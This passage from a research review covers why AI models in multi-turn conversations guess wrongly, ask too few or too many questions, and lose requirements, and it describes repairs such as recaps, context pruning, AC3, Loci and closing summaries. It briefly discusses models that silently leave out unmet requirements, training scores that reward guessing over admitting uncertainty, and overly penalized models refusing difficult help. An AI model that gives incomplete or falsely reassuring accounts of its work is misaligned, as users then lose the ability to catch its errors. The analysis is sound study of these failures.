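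The extra information also caused some new errors. Given the full procedure, models began to mention a later step too early in 35 replies and stopped doing so in seven. The procedure gave the order of the steps but did not show whether the patient was ready for the next one.

The researchers then told six models not to assume what they couldn't observe, and to offer descriptions, conditions or questions instead. The six included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and the older GPT models. The instruction helped, but the models didn't reliably recognize when it applied, and on average 47.5% of their replies still contained an error. GPT-4o judged the replies in both tests. In a sample from the first test, it agreed with human reviewers about 84% of the time on whether a reply contained an error, so the exact rates are uncertain.

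### When a question is worth the effort

Questions cost the user time, and a user who knows the answer to one may still find it annoying. Suppose that the assistant's best guess has a probability $p$ of being wrong, that a wrong guess would cost the user $L$, and that answering a question costs $c$. If the user knows the answer, the assistant should ask when

$$p \times L > c.$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 40% chance that Maya doesn't drive, and that a wrong guess would waste two hours on a viewing. The expected loss from guessing is 48 minutes, far more than the half minute she would need to answer a question. Now suppose the assistant doesn't know whether to sort the flats by rent or by journey time. If it has a 50% chance of choosing wrongly and she could get the list re-sorted in about ten seconds, the expected loss is only five seconds, so it should pick an order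 and say which one it used.

A question is worthless if the answer wouldn't change anything. If every flat on the list were within 30 minutes by both car and bus, the assistant wouldn't need to know how Maya travels. It could check both travel times before deciding whether to ask. $L$ rises sharply when the assistant is about to do something hard to undo. GPT-5.5 should have asked about the sleeping pads before ordering them, even though a stated assumption might have been enough in a draft shopping list.

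To apply the rule, an assistant has to estimate $p$ and $L$, which it may do badly. If it bases $p$ on what most people want, it will ask too few questions of people in unusual situations, who need them most.

Asking several questions at once can burden people more than spreading the same questions out. *EduWild* (2026) examined a sample of 900 real conversations with educational chatbots that teachers had set up. The chatbots often overloaded people, including by asking several questions in one message. The researchers then added controls aimed at the failures they had found and tested the changes with 200 people. The average number of these failures per conversation fell by 65.2%, with mental overload and multiple questions among those that fell most. The participants were adults playing a role, so they may have been more patient than students with real coursework.

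The quality of clarifying questions matters as well as their number. Zheng and colleagues cite research on search systems in which good clarifying questions improved people's results, while poor ones hindered them. They also cite a study in which questions increased trust in the system but required more mental effort. In their own experiment, GPT-5 wrote three candidate questions for each part of a decision. Two researchers then rated each question on whether its answer could change the recommendation, and kept the best. An assistant could apply the same test before asking a question.

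Answering even good questions made people in that experiment check the reply less carefully. To counter this, the assistant could combine the question with a gap statement. After Maya says that she takes the bus, it could write, "I've compared bus times, but I haven't confirmed that any of these landlords accept dogs." This might stop her from feeling that everything is settled, although nobody has tested it. The assistant could also follow its answer with a question that prompts the user to think about it. Zheng and colleagues mention earlier research in which such questions made people better at spotting an AI's flawed claims.

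### Training models to wait or abstain

Instructions can make some models ask more questions, as they did for Gemma 4 in *AgentHabit*, but training may still favour guessing. In *AI Is Trained to Avoid These 3 Words*, an opinion article about learning, Wineburg and Ziv (2025) describe OpenAI's account of why models make things up. They write that a model gets the same training score for "I don't know" as for a wrong answer.

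A little arithmetic shows why that encourages guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability $p$ of being right scores $p$ on average. The model should therefore guess even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. If a wrong answer instead costs $k$ points, guessing is better than abstaining only when

$$p-k(1-p)>0, \quad\text{or}\quad p>\frac{k}{1+k}.$$

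If a wrong answer loses 1 point, the model should answer only when it is more than 50% certain. With a 3-point penalty, the threshold rises to 75%. The model also needs to be well calibrated, since an overconfident one would still answer too often.

In a conversation, the model can also wait for more information. The sharded test counts only the best attempt, so training on that score would encourage the model to guess in every turn. A better score might give 1 point for a correct answer and subtract 1 point for each wrong attempt and 0.1 for each question. If the model has a 30% chance of being right after the first message, guessing immediately scores −0.4 on average. If one question would raise that chance to 90%, asking first scores 0.7. But if the first guess is already 95% likely to be right, guessing scores 0.9, and asking first can't beat that even if the reply removes all doubt.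 Training on this score would encourage the model to ask only when the reply is likely to improve its answer enough to outweigh the penalty for asking.

These scores are illustrations, and the hard part would be choosing penalties that match what users care about. If the penalty for asking questions is too small, the model will keep asking them. It may refuse to help with anything difficult if the penalty for wrong answers is too large. For example, it might answer "Is this the tape?" with "I can't see it" and give the patient no other help.

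Penalizing wrong statements could also make silent incompleteness worse. Maya's assistant risks losing a point if it writes that Mill Lane accepts dogs, but not if it leaves the dog out. To remove that incentive, the scoring would have to cover each of Maya's requirements and give credit for an honest "I don't know whether the landlord accepts dogs", but no credit for omitting the requirement.

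## Summaries, restated requirements and repair

Suppose Maya has doubts about Mill Lane and writes, "To recap, I need a flat for at most £1,400 a month, within 30 minutes of the hospital, where I can keep a dog." Her latest message contains all three requirements, but the context still includes the assistant's old replies, with their driving times and remarks about parking. Researchers have tested how much a reminder like this helps, and whether removing the old replies helps more.

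### Repeating what the user said

Laban and Hayashi tried two kinds of reminder. In the *recap* test, the user restates every shard in one extra message at the end of a sharded conversation, and the model makes a final attempt. In the *snowball* test, each user message adds one shard and repeats all the earlier ones. The scores below are averages over code, databases, maths and tool calls. They date from May 2025, and both models are from 2024.

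| Model | Full request | All shards in one message | Sharded | Snowball | Recap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 90.9 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 84.4 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |

The recap recovered about half of the accuracy GPT-4o had lost (17.5 of 33.9 points), and snowball recovered about 18%. For GPT-4o-mini, the recap recovered 44% and snowball 31%. Laban and Hayashi put the realistic gain from repetition at 15–20%, which matches the snowball result for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4o-mini.

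The recap message contains the same information as the list in the one-message condition. GPT-4o scored 90.9 when it read only the list and 76.6 when the list came at the end of a conversation. It didn't have to gather details from earlier messages in either case, so forgetting is a poor explanation for the 14-point drop. The earlier conversation seems to hurt performance even when the model no longer needs any information from it.

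Why recap beats snowball is less clear, since both end with a complete list of requirements. Recap adds a turn, which gives the model one more try, and that could explain part of its lead. Replacing the recap with a plain "please try again" would have shown how much.

A final recap is also hard to time. Laban and Hayashi call it unrealistic because it has to come in the last turn, and in a real conversation nobody knows in advance which turn that is. Maya might recap after two messages and then remember the dog. Snowball avoids the timing problem, but each message is longer than the one before, so with five shards the user sends 15 pieces of information instead of five.

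An assistant could instead restate the requirements whenever it is about to recommend something, send an email or spend money, although neither test covers this approach. It would need to recognize when a mistake could have consequences, but not to know whether the conversation will continue.

### Taking the old replies away

If the old conversation still causes problems after a recap, the user can start a new one. Laban and Hayashi suggest asking the assistant to "consolidate everything I've told you so far" and pasting the result into a new chat. Models scored well in their tests when given a clean list in one message, but this doesn't show that a model that has already gone wrong will write a clean list. Maya's assistant might well include "commutes by car", so she should read the list before she pastes it.

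Software can also drop the old replies without starting a new chat. Huang and colleagues took real conversations from WildChat and a similar collection, ShareLM, and had four models write the next reply from the full history or a reduced one. The models were Qwen3-4B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-5.2. GPT-5 judged which reply was better.

The most successful way of shortening the conversation history kept the user's messages and replaced each old reply with a one-sentence summary. This often worked better than keeping the full history, and the new replies were about a quarter shorter, partly because the models rehashed old answers less. Keeping only the latest exchange often worked about as well as keeping everything. Quality fell slightly when the models saw only the user's messages, and a lot when they saw only the latest message.

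Huang and colleagues also estimated how often earlier replies contaminate later ones. They used Claude Haiku 4.5 to check 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and it found signs of contamination in 14.3% of them. Of the 150 conversations, 39.3% contained at least one such reply. Most often, GPT-5.2 stuck to the content or style of an earlier answer even though the user had corrected it or asked for something new.

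The researchers then replaced the old replies with irrelevant text of the same length and regenerated the flagged replies. In the three most common categories, every flagged problem disappeared. This is good evidence that the content of the old replies matters, not just their length. But each reply is a random draw, so some of the problems might have disappeared with the original history too. Regenerating the replies from that history would show how many.

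Removing old replies can also cause complete failure. *Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* reports a test in which an agent diagnoses faults with a customer's phone service. The results of its checks appear only on the assistant's side of the conversation. With the full history, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.6 succeeded in 68% to 79% of cases. Without the assistant's messages, all three scored 0%, because the agent repeated the same checks until it ran out of steps.

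Keeping a failed tool call in the conversation history can help a model recover. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, inserted tool failures at 30 points in real coding sessions and gave the model a note about what had gone wrong. Qwen3.6-27B took the right next step 57.8% of the time when the failed call stayed in the history and 45.6% when only the note remained. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, the rates were 55.6% and 51.1% respectively, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence is modest because all 30 points came from six sessions, but it makes sense that a model is less likely to repeat a failed call if it can see the call.

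### Rebuilding the request

The method in *Agentic Context Management*, called AC3, tries to remove the harmful material without losing the task. Before the assistant replies, a second model called the *analyzer* works in three steps:

1. It reads only the user's messages and any standing instructions, and writes one complete statement of what the user wants.
2. It compares the assistant's earlier work with that statement and lists what fits and what doesn't.
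3. If it has found a problem, it replaces the conversation with the statement, a record of the work it judged correct, and the user's latest message.

The third step describes the version called Reset. Other versions add the analysis to the old conversation or rewrite the whole conversation.

The clearest results come from complete sets of sharded tasks, 107 for databases and 100 for code, with GPT-5.4-mini as the assistant.

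| What the assistant read | Databases | Code |
|---|---|---|
| The full conversation | 56.1% | 83.0% |
| A summary that another model wrote, faithful to the conversation | 47.7–53.3% | 79.0–80.0% |
| The user's messages without the assistant's | 69.2% | not given |
| The request as rebuilt by Reset | 75.7% | 92.0% |

The faithful summaries did no better than the full conversation and may have done worse. The summarizing model was told to preserve the content, not to look for errors, and it did not point out a mistake by the assistant in any of 340 summaries. A faithful summary includes any wrong guesses made in the conversation.

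One-sentence summaries did succeed in the study by Huang and colleagues, but those summaries covered only the assistant's replies, so the user's own words remained in the context. A single sentence also leaves little room for details, including wrong ones.

The first step of AC3 works only if the analyzer can't see the assistant's replies. When it could, accuracy on especially hard tasks fell from 80% to 40% in maths, from 53% to 11% in code and from 32% to 8% in databases. The maths and code scores were lower than with no analyzer. Telling the analyzer to consider only what the user had said didn't close the gap. These are single runs on about 20 tasks of each kind, but the drops are large. They suggest that Maya shouldn't rely on a second assistant to check the first one's work if the second can read the first one's reasoning.

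In maths, AC3's apparent gains came only from the 47% of problems where the analyzer's output already contained the answer. In code and databases, the analyzer's output almost never contained the answer.

Results outside the sharded test are weaker. On real chats, GPT-5-mini rated AC3's replies above those written from the full history, but in one check, three other judges rated AC3's replies below those written with the assistant's messages left out. In the phone-service test, the best version of AC3 avoided the collapse to 0% but scored 7 to 12 points lower than using the full history, a gap that could be due to chance. AC3 also needs two or three extra model calls each time it analyzes a turn.

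Reset is also imprecise. The researchers planted one false and one true statement in the assistant's side of each conversation. Reset removed the false one in 123 of 126 conversations, but usually lost the true one as well. It kept only 5 of 66 naturally occurring passages. If Maya's assistant had correctly worked out a monthly rent from a weekly one, Reset would probably lose that figure along with the driving times.

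### Finding the update that went wrong

In *Where Did We Go Wrong?*, Morosini, Sun and Perakis (2026) propose a more selective repair that finds the wrong guess and leaves the rest alone. They treat a conversation as a search through a set of possible goals, such as all the flights a user might want. After each exchange, the assistant applies an *update*, a condition that rules out some goals. If an update rules out the user's actual goal, every later proposal is wrong, however well the assistant handles the messages that follow.

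In one example, the assistant asks what departure time works, and the user answers, "Not before 6 p.m." The assistant records the opposite, that the flight must leave before 6 p.m., which rules out the right flight. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, the assistant can tell that something is wrong but not which update was wrong.

To see how the method finds it, suppose the user has also asked for a direct flight on a Friday, and only six flights exist. (These details and the probabilities below are invented.) The assistant has applied three updates: Friday, before 6 p.m. and direct. Only flight A satisfies all three, so the assistant proposes it, and the user says no.

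| Flight | Day | Departure | Stops | Excluded by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Friday | 3 p.m. | 0 | Nothing, but the user rejected it |
| B | Friday | 7 p.m. | 0 | Time |
| C | Friday | 9 p.m. | 0 | Time |
| D | Saturday | 4 p.m. | 0 | Day |
| E | Friday | 1 p.m. | 1 | Stops |
| F | Saturday | 8 p.m. | 1 | All three |

The method, called Loci, considers each remaining flight in turn and works out which updates must be wrong if the user wants that one. Say that each update has a 90% chance of being right and that all flights were equally likely at the start. Flights B, C, D and E each require one mistake, so each gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081. Flight F requires three mistakes and gets 0.001. Dividing each weight by the total, 0.325, gives the probability $b(x)$ that the user wants flight $x$. The probability that update $i$ is wrong is then

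$$c_i=\sum_x b(x)\,[1-\tilde{\ell}_i(x)],$$

where $\tilde{\ell}_i(x)$ is 1 if the update allows flight $x$ and 0 if it excludes it. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the flights that the update excludes. For the departure time, these are B, C and F, which gives about 50%. The day and the number of stops get about 25% each.

If the most suspicious update has a low score, Loci leaves everything as it is. If the score is very high, Loci deletes the update without asking. In between, it asks the user, in this case, "Do you want to leave before 6 p.m.?" If the user says no, Loci brings back B and C and keeps the Friday and the direct flight. Starting again would also bring back B and C, but the assistant would have to ask about everything a second time.

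Morosini and colleagues first tested Loci by planting wrong updates in games of 20 Questions. At the highest error rate, the update that Loci ranked first was wrong in 74.4% of failed games, compared with 62.8% for the best simpler method. They then let Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, ask its own questions and make its own mistakes. After a wrong guess, the model needed an average of 8.1 more exchanges to reach the right answer with Loci, 20.2 when it checked its updates from the latest backwards (the best simpler method on average), and 41.8 when it started again.

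Llama 3.1 8B was worse than Loci at finding the model's own mistakes. Recovery took longer with the model's ranking of the suspicious updates than with Loci's, and Loci led by an average of 41.1%. Like the analyzer that saw the assistant's replies, the model may have repeated the misunderstanding when it looked for the cause.

Starting again works better in dialogues about bookings, such as finding a cheap hotel in the east of a city. There it took 3.2 exchanges, the fewest of the simpler methods, compared with 2.6 for Loci. A hotel search has only a few requirements, and a direct question can recover each one. Maya's search is closer to this case, so she would lose little by opening a new chat and listing what she needs.

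Loci depends on conditions that many conversations don't meet. The software needs a complete list of possible goals, which exists for flights but not for a wedding speech. The user's goal must stay the same, because otherwise a rejection might mean that the user has changed their mind. In the experiments, the simulated user answered every check correctly. Repair begins only after the user rejects something, but many users in the chat logs didn't object when the assistant failed.

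Loci also can't detect an omission. Suppose Maya's assistant had got the bus times right but never applied her requirement about the dog. No update would have excluded the right flat, so there would be no wrong update to find. If she rejected a flat that didn't allow dogs, the assistant would remove only that flat from the list, and the next one it proposed might not allow dogs either.

### Plans for known problems

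Companies often can't retrain the model behind their assistant, and may be reluctant to change instructions they have already tested. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2026) propose a method called ReIn for this situation. A separate model reads the conversation together with a list of known problems and a recovery plan for each. If it recognizes a problem, it inserts the matching plan as a first step in the assistant's reasoning. The assistant then continues to follow its usual instructions.

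The tests used conversations with an airline and a shop. In some, the user made an ambiguous request, such as "cancel that one" when "that one" could refer to several things, and the plan was to file an internal error report and then complete the task. In others, the user wanted something the assistant couldn't do, and the plan was to hand over to a person. The assistants were Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which are now old. ReIn raised their success rate with each of the five models the researchers used to spot problems. It also helped with two kinds of problem that weren't on the list, contradictory requests and requests outside the service's field.

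The size of the improvement is hard to judge. Without ReIn, the assistants almost never succeeded with ambiguous requests, but success required filing the error report, which the researchers had invented for the study. An assistant that asked "Which booking do you mean?" and cancelled the right one would still have counted as failing if it hadn't filed a report. The comparison is fairer for requests that the assistants couldn't fulfil, because their standard instructions already mentioned handing over to a person. Without ReIn, they succeeded with about 20% of those requests.

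In the main tests, the researchers applied ReIn just after the planted problem. When they applied it at any turn in the airline conversations, it still helped in most scenarios, although it sometimes transferred the user to a person when the test didn't call for that. The smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, helped least because it often failed to detect the problem.

The error report also goes to the company, not the user. It could help the company fix a recurring fault, but Maya wouldn't learn from it that her assistant was unsure how she travels.

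### How conversations end

People have a routine for catching what they have left out of a conversation. *Opening Up Closings* (Schegloff and Sacks, 1973), a study of how telephone calls end, found that speakers rarely go straight from a topic to "goodbye". One of them first says something like "well" or "okay", which adds nothing to the topic and gives the other person a chance to bring up anything still unmentioned. If the other person also passes, they say goodbye.

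A chat with an assistant usually has no such step. The user gets an answer and leaves without either side offering the other a last chance to add something. Because the assistant can't tell which answer will be the last, it would have to offer that chance with every answer the user might act on.

The wording of the offer can matter a great deal. *Reducing Patients' Unmet Concerns in Primary Care* (Heritage, Robinson and colleagues, 2007) reports a trial with 20 family doctors and 224 patients, who listed their concerns before the visit. After each doctor had seen a few patients as usual, half the doctors were randomly assigned to ask whether there was "anything else" the patient wanted to address, and the other half to ask whether there was "something else". Compared with the usual visits, "something else" eliminated 78% of the concerns that would otherwise have gone unaddressed, while "anything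 else" had no measurable effect. Neither question made visits measurably longer.

This is probably because "any" fits more naturally with a negative answer ("I don't have any"). A chatbot that ends its answer with "Let me know if you need anything else" uses the same wording as the question that didn't work, but we can't safely assume that changing one word would have the same effect in a chat.

The doctors also asked their question near the start of the visit, after the patient had described the main problem. This suggests that Maya's assistant should ask, "Is there something else the flat needs to have?" before it draws up a shortlist. The patients had just written down their concerns, so they knew what to say. The question can help people remember what they already know, but not realise that a fact they have never thought of matters.

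### A closing summary for the user

A closing summary can list the gaps that an open question leaves the user to find. It needs four parts, shown here with what Maya's assistant could have written about Mill Lane.

| Part | What belongs in it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements met | Each stated requirement that the assistant has checked, with the evidence | "The rent is £1,350, and your limit is £1,400." |
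| Assumptions made | Guesses that could change the answer | "The 25-minute journey is by car. You haven't said how you'll travel." |
| Items unresolved | Requirements it couldn't confirm, and work that failed | "The listing doesn't mention pets. I also haven't checked the bus or the move-in date." |
| Next action | One step, and who should take it | "Tell me whether you'll drive. If so, ask the agent about your dog before you arrange a viewing." |

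Every requirement should appear somewhere in the first three rows. A summary that listed only the rent and the journey would look just as tidy, so the reader might not notice that the other requirements were missing.

A summary should also include the evidence for its claims, so that the user can check them. Maya would probably object if she read "25 minutes by car", but "Journey: meets your limit" gives her nothing to question. For the same reason, an assistant that sends emails should report what the mail system recorded rather than what the assistant tried to do.

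None of these studies measured whether a summary like this helps users catch gaps. The experiment with planted mistakes suggests only a partial benefit, because people accepted many flawed replies even though their requirements were on the screen. The four-part summary does more of the checking for users by comparing the answer with each requirement. That also makes a wrong summary more dangerous, because a user who reads that the assistant has checked everything has less reason to look again.

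### When the summary is wrong

Because a summary is shorter than the conversation, it can drop a requirement. The risk grows if the assistant keeps summarizing its own summaries. Suppose each summary has a 98% chance of keeping any given requirement, and that losses are independent. The chance that all five of a user's requirements survive ten rounds is about 36%. If the assistant instead works from the user's original messages every time, the tenth summary has about a 90% chance of containing all five. The 98% figure is invented, but the advantage of returning to the original messages doesn't depend on that exact number.

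A summary can also make an old error harder to find. In the original chat, the remark about easy parking is in a message from the assistant. If the assistant summarizes it as "The user commutes by car" and Maya pastes that into a new chat, the guess is now in a message from her. Neither the new assistant nor a method like AC3, which relies on the user's messages, would have any basis for treating it as a guess.

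A reader can find both faults by checking the summary against the user's own words in both directions. Everything Maya asked for should appear in the summary. The dog is missing, so the summary has dropped a requirement. Each line about what she wants should also match something she said. She never said that she commutes by car, so that line is an assumption. If she changed a requirement, only the latest version counts, and changes she considered but rejected don't count. The assistant could make the comparison easier by quoting her words beside each line.

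A model could also do this check, but the results for AC3 suggest giving it only the user's messages and the summary. The model then couldn't interpret some answers to clarifying questions, such as a "No" from Maya when the assistant asks, "Will you drive to work?" *Agentic Context Management* doesn't measure how well the analyzer handles messages that depend on the assistant's words. One could keep the assistant's questions and remove its answers, though a question can also contain a guess ("Do you need one parking space or two?").

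Like rereading the chat, comparing the summary with the user's words won't reveal a failed email or a move-in date that nobody mentioned.
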